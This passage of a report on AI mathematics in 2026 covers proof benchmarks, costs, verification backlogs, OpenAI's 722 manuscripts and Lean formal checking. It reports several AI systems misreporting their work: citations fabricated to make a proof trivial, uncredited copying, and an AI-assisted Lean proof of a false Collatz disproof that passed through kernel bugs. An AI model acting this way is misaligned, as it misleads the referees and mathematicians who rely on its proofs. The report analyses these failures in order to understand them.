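The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Larry Guth estimated that the proof for problem 4 had taken him about two weeks, at a third of his working time. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on the research that led to problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved for $11 with the same general strategy as theirs. Similarity to published work mattered more. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting the author's published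 proof of a related theorem. But ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5 was new. It used a different approach from the human proof, which had taken four to five weeks, and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

### First Proof, October 2026

The third batch tested five systems on ten new problems with proofs of at most 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems and their base models. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A wrong answer could score below zero, which discouraged submitting doubtful proofs. Both the problems and the marking changed, so these results cannot be added to June's, and the difference between them is not a precise measure of progress.

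Jiang and colleagues give the five scores from the organizers' full report:

- ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly.
- GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model with a single prompt, answered seven.
- MerLean, an academic harness built on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, answered four.
- Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, answered three and declined to answer five.
- Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, answered none. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

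First Proof (2026) reports costs of $1,888 for ProofCouncil, $36 for GPT-6 Astra and about $2,000 for Humanize. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, ignoring faults in citation and exposition. The organizers count two more correct answers each for ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model than in June. ProofCouncil's gain is two only if it is credited with June's problem 6, which it never answered.

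MerLean's score is further evidence that a harness does not automatically improve on its base model. Siege withheld doubtful proofs and submitted only five answers, but two were wrong, so in this small sample its submitted proofs were no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's.

### What the errors look like

The June referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. One solution to problem 9 explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 8 was readable and covered easy material at length, but its only support for the crucial step was one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. Those arguments were not sufficient, and the cited books and papers were irrelevant to the claim.

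The amount of detail in a careful human author's paper roughly indicates where the difficulty lies. A referee who relies on this when reading an AI-written proof will look in the wrong places. Litt noticed a related problem in the February solutions, where a crucial mistake might be deep inside a tedious calculation.

Citations often failed to support the claims attached to them. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Guth that doesn't contain it. The invented theorem was essentially the problem itself, so the rest of the proof was trivial. Anyone who looks up the paper can easily catch this fabrication. On problem 5, the model made a much subtler error by citing a real result as holding everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a set of measure zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that gap, and the organizers thought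 a non-expert would struggle to spot the error. On problem 3, two systems cited sources for lemmas that those sources don't contain. One system's lemma was false as stated, and a slightly weaker form of the other's would settle an open conjecture.

Some correct solutions used ideas without credit. For problem 2, ProofCouncil adapted a paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it. The solution followed the paper line by line in places and kept Schwartz's terminology and his labels B, T, D and H. It passed because the mathematics was correct, but the organizers wrote that they would have flagged a human submission like this for plagiarism.

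Some failures were misleading, but ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4 made clear that it did not prove the main result. It also made some progress beyond the existing literature. A referee needs much less effort to assess such an answer than a confident wrong one.

Citations had improved by October, but referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. The best system could by then prove nearly everything in the test, but its write-ups were still hard to read.

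### The price of an attempt and the price of a proof

In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted in Lean. The Decoder and Aarhus University both give the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem. Most of the attempts produced no proof, so this figure is not the price of solving an open problem.

If an attempt costs c dollars on average and a fraction p of attempts succeed, each correct proof costs c/p dollars. DeepMind's success rate was 9/353, or about 2.5 percent. If every attempt had cost $300, the whole project would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each success. The actual figure is uncertain because DeepMind's published costs cover only successful runs and leave out the cost of running AlphaProof, according to *h1* (2026), which describes a rival system. Reporting costs this way can hide failures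 completely. All 16 of the rival system's attempts at one Erdős problem failed, so its average cost per successful run for that problem was "undefined".

The number of successes also depends on how one counts. Some of DeepMind's nine statements were parts or variants of a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, report that the nine belong to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved.

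In their own test, they gave five models one attempt, with a limit of $300, at each of 68 open conjectures chosen for interest and difficulty. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the full run of 68 attempts cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per resolution. Even that may be a low price for a result that would merit a paper in a high-level journal, which was one of their criteria for choosing the problems.

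Adamczewski and Bloom then let GPT-6 Astra try many of the conjectures again, some with larger budgets. It resolved one of them in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time. It also resolved three new ones, each after or alongside at least one failed attempt. On 56 others it failed in all 172 attempts. The total came to over $220,000 for five resolutions. The chance of success therefore depends on the problem and is not 3 percent for every attempt. A given model resolves a few problems cheaply and fails on most, so an average price predicts little about any single problem.

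The same split appears in First Proof. In June, ProofCouncil spent about $1,240 on the six problems it passed and $1,945 on the three it failed. That averages $207 per pass, or $531 when the spending on failures is included. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates $100 to $1,000 of computing for each result in OpenAI's October release, which had 372 results from about 4,000 problems.

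All these figures leave out the cost of checking. If checking costs v dollars per attempt, a confirmed proof costs (c + v)/p. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 per attempt in June and passed half the time, which gives $23 per correct proof in computing alone. If an expert needs a day to check each attempt, and that day is worth $500, the cost rises to $1,023, nearly all of it for checking. When Lean does the checking, v is close to zero.

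A low success rate makes the experts' share of the work much larger. An earlier DeepMind project on the Erdős problems produced proofs in prose. Graders judged 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5 percent "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). At that rate, experts have to read about 15 candidates for every one worth keeping.

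## When proofs arrive faster than they can be checked

An AI system that is often wrong can reduce the total resources needed to get a correct proof and still leave people with more to check. A small model with illustrative numbers makes this precise.

### The cost of a correct proof

Let g be the hours it takes to generate a candidate proof, v the hours it takes to check one, and p the share of candidates that are correct. By the same reasoning as for dollar costs, obtaining a correct proof takes (g + v)/p hours on average.

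Suppose a mathematician spends 500 hours on a proof, a referee needs 20 hours to check it, and 90 percent of such proofs are correct. Each correct proof then takes 520/0.9, or about 578, hours of work on average, and checking makes up 4 percent of that. Suppose instead that an AI system writes a candidate proof in one hour but is right only 20 percent of the time, and the referee still needs 20 hours. Each correct proof then takes 21/0.2, or 105, hours on average, and checking makes up 95 percent of that.

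The total has fallen by more than four fifths, but the referee's share has grown in absolute terms too. Referees used to spend 22 hours for every correct proof and now spend 100. A faster AI system would barely help them. If it wrote its candidates instantly, the cost would fall only from 105 hours to 100. A more reliable system or a quicker way to check would help much more:

| Source of the proof | g | v | p | Hours per correct proof | Hours of checking |
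|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 500 | 20 | 0.9 | 578 | 22 |
| AI system | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 105 | 100 |
| More reliable AI system | 1 | 20 | 0.9 | 23 | 22 |
| AI system with quicker checks | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 15 | 10 |

In practice, p varies widely. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems in the October round of First Proof, but graders accepted only 6.5 percent of the candidates in DeepMind's earlier project on the Erdős problems. With g = 1, v = 20 and p = 0.065, each correct proof takes 323 hours on average.

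In the model, an hour of computing counts the same as an hour of a referee's time, although computing usually costs much less. Every check also takes the same amount of time and gives the right verdict. In practice, a referee may reject a bad proof after two pages or spend weeks on it before finding the mistake.

### How a queue grows and moves

Suppose 20 claimed proofs arrive each month and the available experts can check 12. The queue grows by eight a month and reaches 96 after a year. If the experts take claims in order, a new one then waits eight months. Checking 20 a month would stop the growth but leave 96 claims in the queue. To clear the queue within another year, the experts would have to check 28 a month.

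Faster checking also sends more proofs to the next stage, where other mathematicians study and explain them. Suppose 20 claims arrive each month and 20 percent are correct. Experts who check 12 a month pass on 2.4 correct proofs, and their colleagues, who can study and explain three, keep up. Then a new tool doubles the checking capacity to 24. Leaving aside the old backlog, the experts now check all 20 claims and pass on four correct proofs a month, one more than their colleagues can handle. After a year, 12 correct proofs are waiting to be explained. Checking capacity has doubled, but the number of proofs that get through both stages has risen only from 2.4 to three a month.

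Real queues don't grow forever, because experts ignore claims that look unpromising and submitters lose interest. A queue may therefore be short because the experts have kept up or because they have stopped looking.

### More papers from the same people

Mathematicians are posting more papers. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counted 47,127 entries in the mathematics section of the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026, up 33.5 percent from 35,307 in the same months of 2025. The number of entries rose in 29 of the 30 main subfields.

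Other sciences grew as well, so Nee and colleagues also estimated how unusual the growth in mathematics was. They built a weighted mix of 18 other sections of the server whose growth had closely followed that of mathematics through the end of 2025. If mathematics had kept following this mix in 2026, it would have had 42,113 entries. The actual number was 11.9 percent higher. The comparison fields use AI too, so 11.9 percent is not an estimate of everything AI has added. The researchers did not observe who used AI, but infer its influence from the timing and from the kind of work that increased.

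Much of the growth came from very productive authors. The number of people with at least ten submissions in the eight months rose by 170 percent, although they were still only about one in 200 active authors. Single-author papers rose by 55 percent. If journals send each paper to two referees, an author who writes ten papers in eight months creates a need for 20 referee reports.

However, many new preprints are routine and some will never go to a journal, so a new preprint is not necessarily waiting to be checked. A better place to look for a backlog is a site where volunteers list claims that nobody has assessed.

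### The backlog on the Erdős problems site

Thomas Bloom started the Erdős problems website in 2023 and added a comment function in August 2025. At first, work posted there could be checked very quickly. In November 2025 a contributor, Wouter van Doorn, posted progress on a problem about whole numbers with no repeated prime factors. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Terence Tao objected the same day that the argument had a flaw, but after a rapid exchange he agreed that it was correct.

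Tao also set up a wiki that tracks AI contributions to the site, with a category for claims "pending assessment". In spring 2026 that category jumped to nearly twenty claims, some of them for partial solutions. Tao linked the surge to the release of GPT-5.5 and to publicity about an AI-assisted solution of problem 1196. By August the site held dozens of AI-generated submissions. The two counts may not cover quite the same thing, but neither is evidence that the volunteers had caught up.

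The papers have also become longer, so the work of checking them has grown faster than the number of claims. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages after having an AI system generate the proof, check it and write it up. He said that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it". Many of these submitters don't have the background to judge the result, so they can't explain a doubtful step to someone who agrees to read the paper.

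A correct proof may also turn out not to be new. On Christmas Day 2025, a user announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. A DeepMind team that went through 700 of the site's open problems solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. So an assessor needs to search the literature as well as read the proof, which adds to v even when the proof is short or already in Lean.

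Volunteers and researchers have also confirmed many solutions. The resolved share of the problems in the site's database rose from 35.5 percent at the first snapshot in the online tracker *Erdős problems in the AI era* to 47.2 percent by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports Bloom's estimate that by August AI had solved roughly three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre as the 68 open ones in his and Adamczewski's test. Adamczewski and Bloom record that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29. This fits the model's prediction that confirmed results and the queue both grow when more claims arrive than experts can check.

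The site also depends on a few people, and Tao, one of its best assessors, has stepped away from the community to get his own work done, according to Quanta Magazine.

Organizers of mathematical contests have met the same problem on a smaller scale. First Proof released its first set of questions on a Thursday in February 2026, and by Monday the organizers had received a flood of claimed solutions, according to Scientific American. When the Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project on formulas for mathematical constants such as π, set a challenge in July, one of its two stated goals was to avoid "an unstructured and overwhelming verification process". Formulas suit this goal because a computer can rule out most wrong ones by calculating them to enough decimal places, before anyone has to read a proof.

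### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model on GitHub. They contain solutions or progress on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and published results on roughly 9 percent of them. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

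Leech and colleagues went through the collection in its first four days. By their count, OpenAI described 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported results for special cases of another 27 percent. Only 78 results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes check directly. The rest were general arguments that someone has to follow or formalize.

OpenAI did part of the checking itself by supplying Lean proofs. It said it had formalized the main results of 300 of the 722 manuscripts, about 42 percent, according to *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), Signal Desk's summary of reporting by The Verge. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company also warned that some of the unformalized results might contain errors.

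The warning proved correct within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error that broke an argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These revisions included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson described the corrections as part of an iterative process, as with any research manuscript.

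Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4 percent) were withdrawn, and 17 (2.4 percent) were either corrected or withdrawn. These figures are better read as a lower limit on the number of faults than as error rates. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many manuscripts experts had read closely, and few experts can have read a long paper closely within three days.

The withdrawals also show that the manuscripts depend on one another, which the model leaves out. One of the most important is a 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers. The problem is whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so an expert who checked only the 62 pages would not yet know whether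 the theorem was true. If each of the three papers independently had a 90 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be 73 percent.

By contrast, people could quickly check the release's main result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, all have real part 1/2. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that none of them has a real part above 7/8. The Lean version states this result in nine lines using Mathlib's definition of the function, and an outside user has repeated the check. Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis gave a stronger result by a separate argument.

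Few of the other manuscripts have had this much scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November 12 blog post from a project that teaches Lean to mathematicians, estimates that around 45 percent of the papers include some Lean code. It lists tests that anyone should run before relying on such code, including whether it compiles and whether it states the paper's main theorem, which some of it does not. Five weeks after the release, nobody had run these tests systematically, though the post's author had no reason to expect failures.

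That leaves about 420 manuscripts without a Lean proof of their main result. At 20 hours each, reading them would take 8,400 hours, or between four and five years of full-time work for one person. That is a modest amount if shared among the world's mathematicians, but each paper needs a reader who knows its subject, and a narrow problem may have only a handful of them. Twenty hours is also far too little for a 200-page paper or a badly written one. In a passage posted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". His reaction doesn't show whether the proof is correct, and if other specialists react the same way, nobody will find out by reading it.

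It would help readers to know how OpenAI selected the manuscripts. If it discarded every doubtful answer, p could be very high for the published ones even though the model failed on most of the 4,000 problems. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that the company had not described its procedure, and that outsiders could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in a single attempt or revised it with Lean's help. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. For the other 362, a referee has little besides the text and, in some cases, the code.

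### How nine mathematicians checked the unit distance proof

OpenAI had handled an earlier result very differently. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and mathematicians generally believed he was right. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. The construction used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

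OpenAI released the 18-page proof with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians confirmed that it was correct, discussed its importance and gave a streamlined version of the argument. The proof had therefore been checked before it was made public. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who later took a job at OpenAI, called it "definitely an intimidating construction" in the companion paper. Tim Gowers wrote there that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

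Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days, and substantially improved the original result within weeks. Bloom and three others later used similar methods to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Mathematicians could build on the proof so soon partly because experts had already made it easier to read.

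Checking the same proof in Lean was a much larger job. Epoch AI explains that the formal version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the 18-page proof cites a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. A human expert can accept such a citation immediately. For this proof, review by a few well-chosen readers was a practical alternative to formalization.

The method does not extend to hundreds of results. With nine mathematicians per problem, the 372 problems in the October release would have needed more than 3,300 reviewers, or fewer if each took on several papers. The unit distance result was also short and famous, which made it worth the time of people like Gowers, but most of the October results lack comparable appeal.

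### Who should do the checking

OpenAI prepared the October release with advice from a group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but left much of the checking to whoever was willing to do it. Some mathematicians objected. The Association for Human Mathematics, an independent campaign group, wrote that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and urged its colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, points out that the group speaks only for its members. He compares its complaint to asking the self-taught mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his identities. He thinks mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 results if they understood them.

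Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 essay on proof as a social process, argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that AI has cut the cost of producing an argument to zero while human attention remains limited. They say that a company that posts hundreds of manuscripts is asking mathematicians to drop their own research and work as its unpaid moderators. They conclude that the producer has to show that a result matters, and that posting a file on GitHub obliges nobody to read it.

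Some of this is overstated. Three hours of computing per result is a small amount, but it isn't zero. OpenAI also announced the withdrawal of its faulty papers publicly and explained each one, though DeMillo and Lipton write that it withdrew them "quietly". The model still supports their central point that the results create work for other people. In the example above, AI cut the total time needed for a correct proof from 578 hours to 105, but the time referees spend rose from 22 hours to 100. Aaronson can still be right that the results are valuable.

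A producer can take on more of the work of checking by discarding doubtful proofs, which raises p, or by supplying formal proofs, which lowers v. OpenAI supplied formal proofs for about two fifths of its manuscripts. It has also promised to fund workshops and conferences on the major results that AI produces.

Telling mathematicians to ignore unchecked proofs is only a partial remedy. Someone who has spent years on a problem cannot easily disregard a manuscript that may have solved it, because until somebody checks the proof, they don't know whether to keep working on the problem.

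## Checking by proof assistant

A proof assistant can relieve referees only if its results are reliable and writing a formal proof takes less work than having an expert read an ordinary one. For decades formal proofs were reliable but took far too much work for everyday use. In 2026 AI systems made them much easier to write and became good at finding bugs in the software that checks them.

### How the kernel checks a proof

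Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type `Nat`, Lean's name for the natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression, or term, of that type. If the statement is false, there should be no such term.

De Moura, in *Lean*, a set of slides from 2026, illustrates this with the statement that 3 is odd. A number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. One way to write the theorem and its proof is:

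```
theorem three_odd : ∃ k : Nat, 3 = 2 * k + 1 := ⟨1, rfl⟩
```

The type stands between the first colon and `:=`, and means "there is a natural number k such that 3 = 2k + 1". The term after `:=` consists of the value 1 for k and `rfl`, a proof that both sides of an equation are equal by calculation. The kernel substitutes 1 for k, calculates that 2 · 1 + 1 is 3, and accepts the term. With 2 instead of 1, the right-hand side would be 5 and Lean would reject the proof.

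Longer arguments combine small terms into large ones. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The rule that A and "if A then B" together give B then amounts to applying a function:

```
theorem use_rule (A B : Prop) (h : A → B) (a : A) : B := h a
```

`Prop` is the type of statements. Since `h` turns proofs of A into proofs of B, and `a` is a proof of A, the term `h a` is a proof of B. A proof that a statement holds for every number n is a function that takes n and returns a proof for that n. The term for a research theorem can be enormous, but the kernel checks it using a fixed set of rules like these.

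People and AI systems rarely write such terms themselves. They write instructions, such as the `rw` line in the earlier proof about even numbers, and a part of Lean called the elaborator uses them to build the term. The elaborator is a large, complicated program, but the kernel checks the finished term, so nobody has to trust the elaborator or the AI model that wrote the instructions, even if the model guessed or failed a thousand times first.

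In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, explains why this matters for AI. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, a 1,000-step argument has about a 0.004 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of being correct. Better models make fewer errors, but Kontorovich would not rely even on a system that wrote 100 papers a day and got 99 right, because he would have to read all 100 to find the wrong one. He would much rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs. He concedes that published papers contain errors too, but thinks readers can judge a human author's reliability from many small signs, which don't help when every paper comes from the same machine.

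### What readers still have to trust

A kernel checks that a proof follows from axioms, so a reader needs to know which axioms the author used. The command `#print axioms` lists them. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, which is a form of the axiom of choice.

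An author can add other axioms, even one that asserts the theorem itself, and the kernel will accept the proof. The extra axiom then appears in the list. Any gap still marked with `sorry` also appears there, as `sorryAx`.

The list of axioms a proof uses can change even if the proof file does not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-theorem file that used two axioms under one release of Lean and three under the next, because the newer release proved a routine fact in a different way. The theorem's meaning did not change. Two of the website's 26 Lean files no longer compiled under the newest release. A formal proof therefore needs either maintenance or a record of the exact software that accepted it.

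Lean files can also run programs while Lean processes them, and these programs could interfere with the checking. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for checking them.

To use comparator, someone writes a challenge file that states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI system supplies a solution file, and comparator checks that it proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura gives an example where the challenge asks for a number called `large` and a proof that 37 is less than `large`. A solution may choose 38, but it may not change 37 to 7. No kernel can check whether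 the challenge file says what the mathematician meant.

The logic itself could also be flawed. Hales discusses this worry in his October 2026 guest post on Lean's reliability for Tao's blog. In 1901 Bertrand Russell noticed that the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves leads to a contradiction, since it would be an element of itself exactly if it were not. Mathematicians found two ways to avoid the contradiction. Set theory restricts which sets exist, while type theory, on which Lean relies, makes Russell's set a syntax error. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms.

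Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if a slightly stronger version of standard set theory is. This version adds the axiom that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean's logic and this set theory also have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who accepts this set theory therefore has no reason to doubt Lean's logic for such theorems, although the kernel that implements the logic may still contain bugs.

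### The falling cost of formalization

In September 2025, Kontorovich could not state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, because its libraries lacked the definitions. He feared that formalization would never catch up. If new mathematics grows like e^(δt) over time t, and formal libraries grow like e^(εt), then the formalized share changes like e^((ε−δ)t). This share shrinks if δ is larger than ε, as he thought it was. He saw AI as the only way to raise ε enough.

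This began to happen within months, and Hales lists several milestones. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, but people had to help whenever its AI system got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban posted 130,000 lines of formal topology, which had taken two weeks and covered large parts of a standard textbook. In March Math Inc. formalized the proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and in May a group at Meta formalized much of the content of 26 textbooks.

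Tao saw the change in his own project, which formalizes laborious numerical estimates from number theory in Lean. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, he wrote on Mastodon on June 21, 2026 that for some weeks AI had been completing almost all of the project's tasks within hours. Shortly before, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks. Those weeks include the time a task waited for a volunteer, so the work itself sped up by less than the comparison suggests. The AI proofs were also hundreds of lines longer than human ones, with redundant code and poorly chosen levels of generality, and Tao found that reading and organizing them had become the bottleneck.

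### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The largest demonstration came in August. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had started a community project in 2024 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. He holds a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic assigned dozens of Claude agents the same goal. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively.

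They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent can choose an unproved statement, prove it using other statements in the graph, and leave those for other agents to prove. Statements and proofs are in separate files, so Lean can compile them faster. Each statement also has a plain English description, so agents can search for results they need. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones.

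According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, this run began on August 7 and reached the final theorem on August 17. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish one major part, a theorem of Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

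The agents followed a published account of Wiles's proof, so they did not have to find the argument themselves. They also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one. The 11 days do not include the failed attempts, which supplied about 7 percent of the final code, not counting automatically generated boilerplate.

The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without boilerplate. It contains no `sorry` and uses only the three standard axioms. Both comparator and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it. The model generated about six billion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 460 per line of code.

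The team behind the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture wrote about 25,000 lines per work-year. At that rate, the 10.5 million lines of the Fermat proof would take 420 work-years. This estimate overstates the labor saved, because lines in different proof assistants are not equivalent and machines write more lines than necessary. Math Inc. later cut its sphere-packing proof from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. If the Fermat proof could be cut by the same proportion, the estimate would still be 168 work-years.

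Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the code, as he recounts on Xena. He put the files in a sandbox in case they contained something harmful, and quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile them. He told the company that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled the proof there.

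Buzzard told The Next Web that mathematicians learned nothing about mathematics from the result, since everyone already knew the theorem was true. He was impressed by what it shows about formalization. The proof has many layers, each using the one below, so he concluded that AI-written formal mathematics is now robust enough for others to build on. Anthropic acknowledges that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept, so for now its theorems are easier to rely on than to merge into that shared library.

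Smaller projects no longer need a company's resources. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed in September that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves, and that the Fermat proof had "hardly caused a stir".

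AI has raised Kontorovich's ε, but it has also raised δ by producing new mathematics. Whether the formalized share of mathematics is now growing depends on which rises faster. Counting lines of code won't show which, because a million lines of machine-written Lean may contain much less mathematics than a million lines of Mathlib.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Less than two weeks before the Fermat run began, Lean's kernel had accepted a proof of a false statement. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve the number when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

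On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the bug could have made the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Gopinathan reported the bug, and the developers posted a fix within an hour.

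The kernel had omitted a check on one complicated kind of type definition. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug, and the false proof depended on both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed its bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

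De Moura stresses that the bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. He concludes that independent checkers still work, since the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs, but that users have to keep both programs up to date. He also rejects the suggestion that Lean should restrict the advanced programming features that could be used to reach the bug, because an attacker could get around such a restriction. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input on its own.

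Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). The kernels of HOL Light and HOL4 contain only a few basic principles. Developers use these to construct complicated data types outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks and understands why others avoid it, but he considers the smaller kernels safer. He also doubts the value of storing complete proof terms for a second program to check. They take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no independent checker that had caught an error the main kernel missed.

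Two days later, de Moura gave examples. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel for further mistakes. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had presented false results based on these mistakes as real theorems, so the examples don't show that a second checker has ever exposed a false result that people believed. But they do answer Paulson's doubt that a second checker can catch what the first misses. His case for small kernels still stands, and Lean's developers have since begun to simplify theirs.

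The episode was also unusually easy to notice because a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would be major news. A false proof of an obscure lemma would attract much less suspicion. But anyone can recheck old formal proofs with the corrected kernel to see which ones fail.

### Who checks the checker

If two checkers each accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. Real checkers are less independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the design. Even when the bugs are unrelated, the one-in-a-million estimate can fail if someone searches for weaknesses in both checkers, as shown by the bad Collatz proof that two programs accepted because of different bugs.

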